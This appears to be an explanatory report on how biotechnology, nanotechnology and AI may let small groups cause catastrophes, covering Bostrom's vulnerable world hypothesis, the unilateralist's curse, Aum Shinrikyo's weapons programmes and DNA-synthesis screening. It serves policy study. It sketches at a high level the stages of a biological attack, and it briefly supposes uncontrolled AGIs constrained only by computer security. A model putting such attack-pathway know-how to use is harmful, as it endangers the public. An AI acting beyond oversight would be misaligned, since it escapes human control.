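# The spread of biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing: catastrophic risks and the case for open or controlled governance

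## What spreads, and what open and controlled governance mean

Biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing are general-purpose technologies. People use them to make vaccines, materials and software, and could in principle use the same knowledge and many of the same machines to make weapons. Through most of the twentieth century, only states could afford the means to kill millions of people. Since about 2000, some scientists, philosophers and policy researchers have argued that these technologies may allow a small group, or even one person, to cause destruction on that scale.

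People who take the danger seriously disagree about how to reduce it. Some favour open governance, in which a technology is widely accessible and many independent actors make decisions about it. Others favour controlled governance, in which access is restricted or monitored and one or a few authorities set and enforce the rules.

In this report, biotechnology mainly means reading, writing and editing genetic material. Nanotechnology is precise control over the structure of matter. The worries concern its most advanced form, atomically precise manufacturing, which is still hypothetical and would build products by placing atoms or molecules exactly. Computing includes software, the chips that run it, and artificial intelligence (AI).

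### Joy's diagnosis

Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote an early and influential account of the worry in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because he thought they differed from nuclear weapons in the same ways.

Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, raw materials that almost nobody could get and information that governments guarded closely. Chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale operations. Joy argued that the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, and that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." They could also replicate. A bomb explodes once, whereas an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can multiply after its release, so the harm no longer depends on how much the attacker built. Joy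 called the combination "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and proposed "relinquishment", the giving up of certain lines of research altogether.

Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that would build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years. Seventeen years later, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) still put the most advanced nanotechnology decades away. A computer worm costs little and copies itself, but Joy considered replication on networks mostly a nuisance, since at worst it took down a machine or a network. His phrase "knowledge alone" is also an overstatement, because someone who knows the genome of a virus still needs the molecules, the equipment and the practical skill to work with them.

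### What can spread

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more people, groups or states. A capability has several parts, which spread at very different speeds.

Published knowledge spreads fastest and nobody can recall it, so the decision to publish is practically the only point at which it can be controlled. *Dual use in the 21st century* (Ienca and Vayena, 2018) recounts how, in the early 2010s, two papers on the experimental creation of H5N1 bird flu viruses led researchers to adopt a voluntary year-long moratorium. During that year, scientists, ethicists and officials debated whether anyone should do or publish such work.

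Designs are knowledge in a form that a machine can use, such as a blueprint for a 3D printer, a DNA sequence, or the trained parameters of an AI model. Copying them costs almost nothing. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes two failed attempts to restrict them. Meta offered the parameters of its language model LLaMA only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them to the public within a week. Google Research described a technique for imitating artistic styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. One person reproduced the technique within eleven days and published the result. The Google case is the more difficult one for anybody who hopes to control designs, because the published description was enough to reproduce the technique without a leak.

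Materials are among the slowest things to spread. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford, contrasts the new technologies with nuclear weapons, which need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, rare materials that governments can control. Nuclear weapons work is also bulky enough that satellites can pick up useful signs of it, as Peterson and colleagues note, whereas a biological weapons effort might occupy one small laboratory.

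Equipment spreads through the market as prices fall and models improve, and its spread can weaken control over other things. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how benchtop synthesisers print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, where controls on companies that sell DNA by mail don't apply. Similarly, a 3D printer can make a controlled product, such as a firearm, from an uncontrolled file.

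Skill spreads differently because people acquire it through practice and cannot simply copy it from a file. Ienca and Vayena describe a growing movement of amateur biologists who work in garage laboratories, often without formal training, and say that isolated individuals could conceivably do harm "if sufficiently skilled and motivated". One of the main disputes about biotechnology is how much those two conditions limit the risk.

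People can use a finished tool without the skill needed to build it. Stuxnet was among the most sophisticated pieces of malicious software of its day. According to Peterson and colleagues, once others understood how it worked, less advanced attackers who could never have built it were able to reuse it. AI may have this effect in many fields at once. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes the frontier, meaning the best system at any moment, from a fixed level of ability. The frontier gets more expensive every year. Once somebody has reached a fixed level, it gets cheaper so quickly that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year in the same way. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants,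 but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

An attacker needs the whole bundle, so the capability spreads only as fast as the slowest part he cannot do without. That part is a choke point if it is a scarce input that somebody can use to restrict the capability. Enriched uranium has been one for eighty years. But a choke point lasts only until there is a substitute, and most of the examples above involve substitution, with a machine replacing a supplier or a tool replacing a skill.

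Restricting any of these things is hard because attackers are not the only people who want them. Dual-use knowledge and tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The World Health Organization uses a related term, "dual use research of concern", for life-science research that is meant to do good but could easily be misapplied, and its definition covers accidental as well as deliberate harm. Ienca and Vayena acknowledge that nearly any technology could be called dual use, so the label alone is not enough to decide what to restrict. The balance of benefit and risk also varies by case. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI systems for drug discovery, which can also find new toxins. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using such a system, so access could be limited to a small group while everybody still had the medicines.

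### Who may have it, and who decides

The phrase "open or controlled" conflates two questions: who may have or use the technology (access) and who makes the rules (authority).

Seger and colleagues found the same confusion in the phrase "democratising AI", which companies use to mean wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of the profits, or a wider say over how society governs it. Only the last concerns authority, and it can conflict with the others. For example, if the public wants access to a system restricted, giving the public more say would reduce access. Treating access and authority as separate questions gives four combinations.

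| | Many independent decision-makers | One or a few authorities |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide access** | Open-source software | Free use under state surveillance |
| **Restricted access** | DNA companies that screen orders voluntarily | State custody of weapons-grade uranium |

Anyone may run open-source software, change it and pass it on, and no authority can recall it. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion on roughly these terms, asking only that users accept its conditions. Even this open release began with a decision by a single company, which bound everyone else.

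Wide access can also exist under central authority. In a state that records internet traffic, anybody may go online, but an agency decides which uses to forbid and watches for them. Peterson and colleagues think that preventing biological attacks this way would require monitoring on the level of a pervasive surveillance state.

DNA synthesis shows that companies can restrict a technology without a central authority requiring it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* that researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and that by the middle of that decade private firms had developed screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily. A company checks each order for sequences linked to pathogens or toxins, looks into the customer if it finds one, and may refuse the sale. In *It's Not Safe to Leave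 Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an industry executive, asks Congress for binding rules because a firm that skips the checks may win the order.

Controls on synthetic DNA are moving from voluntary practice towards government rules. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who takes federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces this shift towards executive and legislative action and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

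States hold weapons-grade uranium and decide who else may have it. Most other arrangements fall between this level of control and full openness. An AI company can let the public send queries to a model without sharing its parameters, or can release stronger versions in stages. The LLaMA leak is a reason to classify such arrangements by the access people actually have, which may differ considerably from the access they were meant to have.

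### How the risks overlap

The three technologies overlap. Peterson and colleagues claim that biotechnology risks are a subset of nanotechnology risks, and that cyber risks are a subset of the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use AGI to mean AI that exceeds human ability in all intellectual tasks.

On the physical side, they start from the fact that living cells run on molecular machines. Biotechnology works with machines similar to those already found in nature, while nanotechnology, as they broadly define it, covers every system of molecular machines that anyone could build. An attacker with mature nanotechnology could do everything a biological attacker can, and more. On the software side, today's computer break-ins are a small part of what an AGI could do.

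Peterson and colleagues claim that mature nanotechnology would make possible every biological attack, as well as attacks that no biologist could mount. A world safe against all nanotechnological attacks would therefore be safe against all biological ones, but a world safe against biological attacks would not necessarily be safe against nanotechnology. A society that cannot stop biological attacks is certainly not ready for nanotechnology, and likewise a society with insecure computers is not ready for AGI. Peterson and colleagues therefore see work on the nearer dangers as practice for the later ones, with institutions and methods that carry over. They also treat computer security as a precondition of AI safety, because the only limits on AGIs at large in the world would be those that other computer systems enforce, and insecure systems cannot enforce them.

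The physical half of the claim is nearly true by definition, because the authors count biotechnology within the first of their four levels of nanotechnology. The claim is also only about kinds of attack, not who can carry them out or when. Biotechnology already exists, but the defences that might one day protect a world full of nanotechnology do not, so counting biotechnology as nanotechnology offers little help in the meantime. The two pairs are also linked, because computing could add to biological risk. Toner accepts that AI with strong research abilities could make it much easier to release a new biological weapon.

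### Five premises and a hidden assumption

The argument for central control has five premises, which the sections that follow test in turn, together with an assumption that usually goes unstated.

1. Small groups will gain the capability to cause a catastrophe.
2. Some of them will use it.
3. Defence will not keep up.
4. Controls can work.
5. Controls cost less than the danger they remove.

Joy's diagnosis is a version of premise 1. Premise 2 depends on the number of people who hold a capability. When very many people hold it, there is still reason to worry even if almost none of them would want to use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made this reasoning precise.

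Toner sets out a similar argument for AI: AI is advancing, it could make massively harmful attacks much easier, enough people would attempt them, and society cannot at present reliably prevent them, so the only answer is to keep the dangerous models from spreading. She accepts everything but the conclusion. She thinks a serious attempt to stop the spread indefinitely would both fail and damage freedom, so she rejects premises 4 and 5. She also disputes premise 3, because inadequate defences now do not show that defences must remain inadequate, and she would use the delay before a capability spreads to strengthen them.

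Nuclear weapons are the usual evidence for premise 4. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* grants that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable, at enormous cost, because enriched uranium was a physical bottleneck. Whether the premise applies to another technology depends heavily on whether that technology has its own bottleneck.

For premise 5 the Future of Humanity Institute offers a rough calculation. World output in 2014 was about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, all future output has a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. Suppose that the chance of a technological catastrophe is 10 per cent over a century, or 0.1 per cent a year, and that it would destroy a tenth of that value:

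0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion = $200 billion a year

That sum is what complete protection would be worth, not counting deaths. The weak point is the 10 per cent estimate, which rests on the opinions of people at a 2008 conference in Oxford who put the chance above that figure. The estimate also covers technological catastrophes of every kind, including those that states might cause. A control system that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth of the sum, to be weighed against the money spent, the research lost and the danger of abuse.

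If all five premises are true, they show that some form of control is worth having. They support central control only if we also assume that control needs a centre. There is a reasonable case for this assumption. Gammack observes that under voluntary screening, one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. A central authority could compel that provider to screen properly. Ienca and Vayena argue instead that no single authority could keep track of the growing number of actors and fields. They propose rules made at many levels, from research institutions to international bodies, but they leave open how anyone would enforce those rules against a careless provider like the one in Gammack's example.

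## How wide access becomes a catastrophic risk

The argument for control starts from the claims that small groups will become able to cause a catastrophe and that some of them will do so. Bostrom combined these claims into a single argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most balls drawn so far were white, meaning beneficial, and the rest were shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a drawn ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

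### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation does enough to leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features.

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
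2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for more than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks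 even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that nobody could settle the matter statistically before either drawing a black ball or emptying the urn. Even if the hypothesis is true, civilisation might survive by leaving the default condition in time, for example through the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses.

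### Which vulnerabilities come from proliferation

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, and wide access is central to only one of them.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Proliferation creates this type of vulnerability. Almost nobody would release a doomsday pathogen, but if enough people are able to, the few who would are probably among them.

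In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a version of the Cold War in which either superpower could destroy the other's nuclear forces by striking first. In reality, missile submarines were so hard to find that each side could expect retaliation. A technology that made submarines easy to track might have led two frightened but otherwise ordinary governments into war. The danger comes from the incentives and would exist with only two states, though the spread of weapons to more states could make it worse.

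In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that present trends would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. The harm depends on wide use, but no individual driver or factory owner has a dangerous capability that anyone could take away.

Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that turns a well-intended discovery into a disaster. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, their successors predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test, but the actual yield was 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. A similar mistake in the first calculation could have been catastrophic. Wide access could increase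 this danger by allowing more people to run risky experiments, although a single well-run laboratory would be enough to cause such an accident.

### Ease and destructiveness

Bostrom illustrates Type 1 by changing one fact about physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need scarce plutonium or enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough.

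Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would be getting close to it. Few would stop publishing if he asked them to without explaining why, and explaining would spread the secret. A government that believed him could close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. It could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but these are everywhere.

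Bostrom then varies how hard the weapon is to make and how much damage it does.

| Scenario | What it takes | What one success destroys | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | One person with common materials | A city | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | Part of a city | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | Billions of lives | Yes |

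If nuclear bombs were easy to make, civilisation would be vulnerable because hundreds of people would each destroy a city, without coordinating. One person could not devastate civilisation alone, because building hundreds of bombs and moving them to hundreds of cities undetected would still be very hard. If a bomb instead took a team a year to build and yielded only a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might survive, although a rich terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous.

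Bio-doom needs the same team and the same year of work, but it produces an organism that can kill billions after being released in one place. Only one team in the world has to succeed, and Bostrom expects that one would within a few years. So a technology can be a black ball if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. The self-replication that worried Joy matters so much because it lets a single release cause extreme harm.

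### Many people, small odds

Suppose that *N* people are capable of causing a catastrophe, and that each has a probability *q* of both trying and succeeding. If they act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1−*q*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−*q*)^*N*

With *q* at one in 10 million, the results are as follows.

| Capable people | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one |
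|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | about 63% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *q*, but they show that risk can rise from slight to probable without any individual becoming more dangerous. The chance grows almost in proportion to *N* while it is small, then levels off as it approaches certainty. The last column is the relevant one for a danger like bio-doom, but the middle column is a better guide for easy nukes, which would take hundreds of successes to devastate civilisation. If all 8 billion people alive could make such a bomb, the same *q* would mean about 800 destroyed cities.

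*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) adds time to this calculation. In its model, *E* entities are able to end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in a given year. Civilisation then has a (1−*P*)^(*Ey*) chance of lasting *y* years, and its median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. To estimate *E* for biotechnology, Sotos counted the people who had written at least five articles indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000.

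If each of those authors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the catastrophe, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). The paper considers the objection that an attacker would also need a great deal of money. If only 2,755 entities had enough, the median would be 251 years. With two, the number Sotos gives for nuclear weapons, it would be nearly 350,000 years.

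The result therefore depends on who counts as capable. Sotos means someone with the "full stack", which includes the means to make or obtain the weapon and to deliver it. By that standard his count of authors is far too high, and he concedes that the number of people engineering artificial organisms is certainly far smaller. For nuclear weapons, he counts only the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known.

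The other weak point is the assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently. One attack might inspire others, which would make successes cluster. Uncertainty about whether the technology works can lower the estimated risk. If there is an even chance that the weapon cannot work at all and an even chance that *q* is two in 10 million, the average is still one in 10 million, but the chance of a catastrophe with 10 million people falls from 63 to 43 per cent, because in half the cases everyone fails. Sotos also holds *E* and *P* constant, which he says is unlikely in a real civilisation, where defences, politics and access all change.

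### Would anyone do it?

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most important test of whether a group with the means would act. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes with the help of senior members, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that research to assess the cult's biological work.

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would avert, then taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. A humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election appears to have prompted that final change. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and two dozen or so properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional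 weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

Between 1990 and 1993 Aum tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and repeatedly released the results in and around Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. Even if it had, he expects it would have struggled to grow and spread the material. The programme's leader lacked practical experience with bacteria, and his team began production without evidence that its strains were dangerous.

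Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme killed people, while its biological programme did not. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, gives Danzig's explanation for the difference. He says a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

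The Aum case is strong evidence that a group can combine the motive with money, education and years of persistence, but much weaker evidence that such a group can succeed with biology. Bleek attributes the failure as much to Aum's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Aum also doesn't fully fit the definition of the apocalyptic residual, since its members expected to survive. But a group can attempt something that would devastate civilisation without wanting everyone dead or being ready to die itself.

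Such attempts have been rare. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons: Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to American media and politicians in 2001. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes past predictions by several senior public figures and political scientists that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No biological catastrophe followed. But few people had the necessary skill during those years, so the record cannot show whether attacks were rare because few people wanted to carry them out or because few could.

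There is little research on the motive by itself. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He supports this with a list of motives, including ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity, but has no survey or count. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, observes that the properties of these people have received little attention. He argues that membership of the residual is not fixed and that totalitarian regimes and ideologies help to produce it. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whom persecution in China's Cultural Revolution turns against humanity. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is correct, oppressive surveillance could create some of the people it was supposed to catch.

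Whether people with the skill also have the motive depends partly on why they learned it. Some might learn it to attack. Sotos notes that a single such person, with a *P* of 1, reduces civilisation's median survival time in his model to zero. Others might learn it for an ordinary job, and Sotos imagines a future in which a million hospital staff write customised viruses to treat cancer. If each could end civilisation, keeping the risk below 1 per cent over ten years would require each person's annual probability of doing so to be less than one in a billion, which he suspects is impossible given human nature. Bostrom thinks that screening job applicants could help in the early years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it.

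Bostrom is much less hopeful about shrinking the residual in general. In the arithmetic above, halving a small *q* roughly halves the risk, but he estimates that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His estimate is lower because he is uncertain how destructive the technology will be. Devastation might require one attacker or thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers therefore saves civilisation only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one.

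### Harm without malice

Wide access can also lead to disaster when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone, but has to estimate the benefit and may get it wrong.

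Suppose the action is harmful, and each of five members has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. With twenty members it is 88 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. A large group's average judgment may be excellent, but its most optimistic member decides what happens, and that member tends to be more optimistic in larger groups.

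In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and a grazier named Thomas Austin did. He expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether that decision was a mistake.

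Screening for malice would do nothing about this problem. But well-meaning people can respond to reasons, so the curse has remedies that would be useless against a group like Aum. Those able to act can pool their information, vote or defer to an institution. They can also require a larger expected benefit before acting alone, and raise that threshold as the number of people able to act grows. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

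None of this necessarily requires a central authority, but national rules may only recreate the problem among countries. If each country decides for itself whether to allow an experiment, the most permissive country decides for everyone. A system in which any member can veto an action has the opposite fault. The most pessimistic judgment prevails, and the group will reject actions that would have helped it.

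Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, that history seems to favour people who acted alone. Most of those with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies were perhaps so deferential to authority that some reckless independence brought them closer to the right balance. Neither reply shows that the historical record is misleading. But even if past leaks and discoveries did more good than harm on average, that offers little reassurance when the next mistake might be irreversible.

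### Objections to the urn

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing at all. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's paper, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing a rise in the harm small groups can do, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person acting alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the paper on the unilateralist's curse, who found that weapons became enormously more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

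This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that the trend is already visible. It has less force against Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns some future level of technology and doesn't depend on a steady rise. In his alternative history, where nuclear weapons are easy to make, a chart drawn in 1932 would have shown no sign of the danger. Hanson's other complaint is harder to answer. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he fears that designing policies around extreme and unlikely scenarios will likewise make them bad, since one can imagine equally extreme scenarios in which strong government causes the disaster.

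Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor because, he argues, each technology grows out of others in steps that engineers can describe. He proposes charting these connections in a "tech tree" so that people could locate the black balls in advance and avoid them. Bostrom partly anticipates this. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and he favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones. The two disagree about how much anyone can foresee. Castle Bravo's designers were leading experts, yet their device's yield was more than twice what they had predicted. A tech tree would also raise Szilard's dilemma again, because one detailed enough to steer researchers away from a black ball would help an attacker find it.

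Another line of criticism focuses on the vulnerability of the society under attack. David Manheim's "fragile world hypothesis", which Ćirković cites, treats the complexity and fragility of society as a source of existential risk. Similarly, Sotos notes that a civilisation-ending technology need not be very lethal, because a densely populated world relies on infrastructure and finely tuned industrial processes whose disruption could complete the collapse. On this view, an invention that a robust society would survive may destroy a fragile one. That widens the range of dangerous technologies, but it also means that a society can protect itself by becoming more resilient, without first identifying who might attack it.

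*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes furthest and argues that the danger is a reason for more openness, mainly because some technologies are antidotes to others. If an urn holds one black ball and one white ball that cancels it, drawing one at a time gives an even chance of disaster, but drawing both together is safe. More inventors working at once would therefore make an antidote more likely to arrive in time, and faster progress would shorten any gap between a danger and its antidote. Restrictions could backfire by delaying antidotes along with dangers. The essay's example is laser enrichment of uranium, a technique that Bostrom wants scientists to leave alone. It argues that a ban would stop law-abiding power companies but barely affect North Korea or Iran.

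The argument depends on every danger having an antidote. The essay derives this from the assumption that a world with all possible technologies would be stable, but Bostrom explicitly allows that destruction might still have the advantage in such a world. Faster invention would also shorten only some of the steps needed to stop an attack. Sotos points out that unless people have already been vaccinated, defenders must detect the attack, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold.

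## Biotechnology: what a small group can and cannot yet do

People discuss biotechnology more than nanotechnology or computing because it looks closest to giving small groups the capability to cause a catastrophe. A pathogen replicates, so an attacker would not have to make or move much of it. The tools are small, and hospitals, breweries and universities use them every day, so a purchase reveals little about the buyer's intentions. Costs have also fallen. Sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Kits for assembling and growing proteins and viruses sell online for a few hundred dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

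These prices can mislead. Sequencing is reading, and somebody who can read a genome cheaply may still be unable to make anything from it.

### The path from knowledge to harm

A biological attack would have to pass through roughly five stages, and progress has been very uneven across them.

| Stage | What has become easier | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Genomes and methods are public, and AI models explain them | Telling sound advice from plausible mistakes |
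| Materials | Companies sell synthetic DNA by mail, and machines can print it on site | Getting past suppliers that check orders and customers |
| Laboratory skill | Kits, videos and AI advice help with routine steps | Practice, and working out why an experiment failed |
| Production | Commercial equipment is smaller and better | Keeping the product potent, and the makers safe and unnoticed |
| Release | Comparatively little | Causing infection outside the laboratory |

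A contagious agent would reduce the work at the last two stages, so most worry about civilisation-scale harm concerns diseases that pass from person to person.

How much a new tool helps an attacking group depends on what was stopping it before. Suppose a group has an even chance of getting through each of the five stages, and the chances are independent. It would get through all five about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5), and a tool that guaranteed success at one stage would only double that to 6 per cent. But if the group were already nearly certain to get through four stages and had a 1 per cent chance at the fifth, a tool that solved the fifth would multiply its chance of success almost a hundredfold.

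Lack of laboratory skill is usually cited as what stops a small group from making a biological weapon. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that nobody can fully write it down. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a deadly agent takes much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A researcher has to recognise what went wrong in a delicate experiment and know what to change in the next one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), partly from interviews with former weapons scientists, that even state programmes had trouble passing such knowledge from one team to another. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed to make an effective biological weapon despite having money and several years to work on it.

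Some people dispute that the barrier is so high. Some laboratory work that once took an apprenticeship can now be done with a kit, and beginners can watch videos of experts doing much of the rest. Until recently, both sides relied mostly on case studies and intuition, because hardly anyone had measured what beginners can do.

### Three disputes over published research

Experienced scientists in well-equipped laboratories carried out all of the experiments most often cited as warnings. These experiments are poor evidence of what amateurs can do, but they show how governments and journals respond when a dangerous possibility becomes public.

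In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and colleagues at Stony Brook University reported in *Science* that they had made infectious poliovirus using the virus's published sequence and DNA from a commercial supplier. The genome scientist Craig Venter and others attacked the publication as irresponsible, and the congressman Dave Weldon introduced a resolution criticising the journal. Wimmer's side replied that the public needed to know that a virus could be made this way. Kathleen Vogel, who later interviewed members of the team, found that its success owed much to know-how the laboratory had built up over many years.

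No ban followed, but DNA companies began to screen orders, and in 2004 the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Epstein and colleagues describe the history of American screening as a series of reactive steps by government and private organisations.

The synthesis of horsepox caused a similar argument. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt this apparently extinct virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000 and published the work in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. A drug company paid for the research, hoping for a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics including Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University thought the paper made smallpox easier to recreate for little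 medical gain, since a safer vaccine already existed. Evans replied that the poliovirus work had shown long before that synthesizing a virus was feasible, and the journal's own dual-use committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The team had told Canadian authorities what it planned but, according to a World Health Organization report, the researchers suspected that those authorities had not fully appreciated the significance of the work. International limits covered smallpox DNA but not horsepox.

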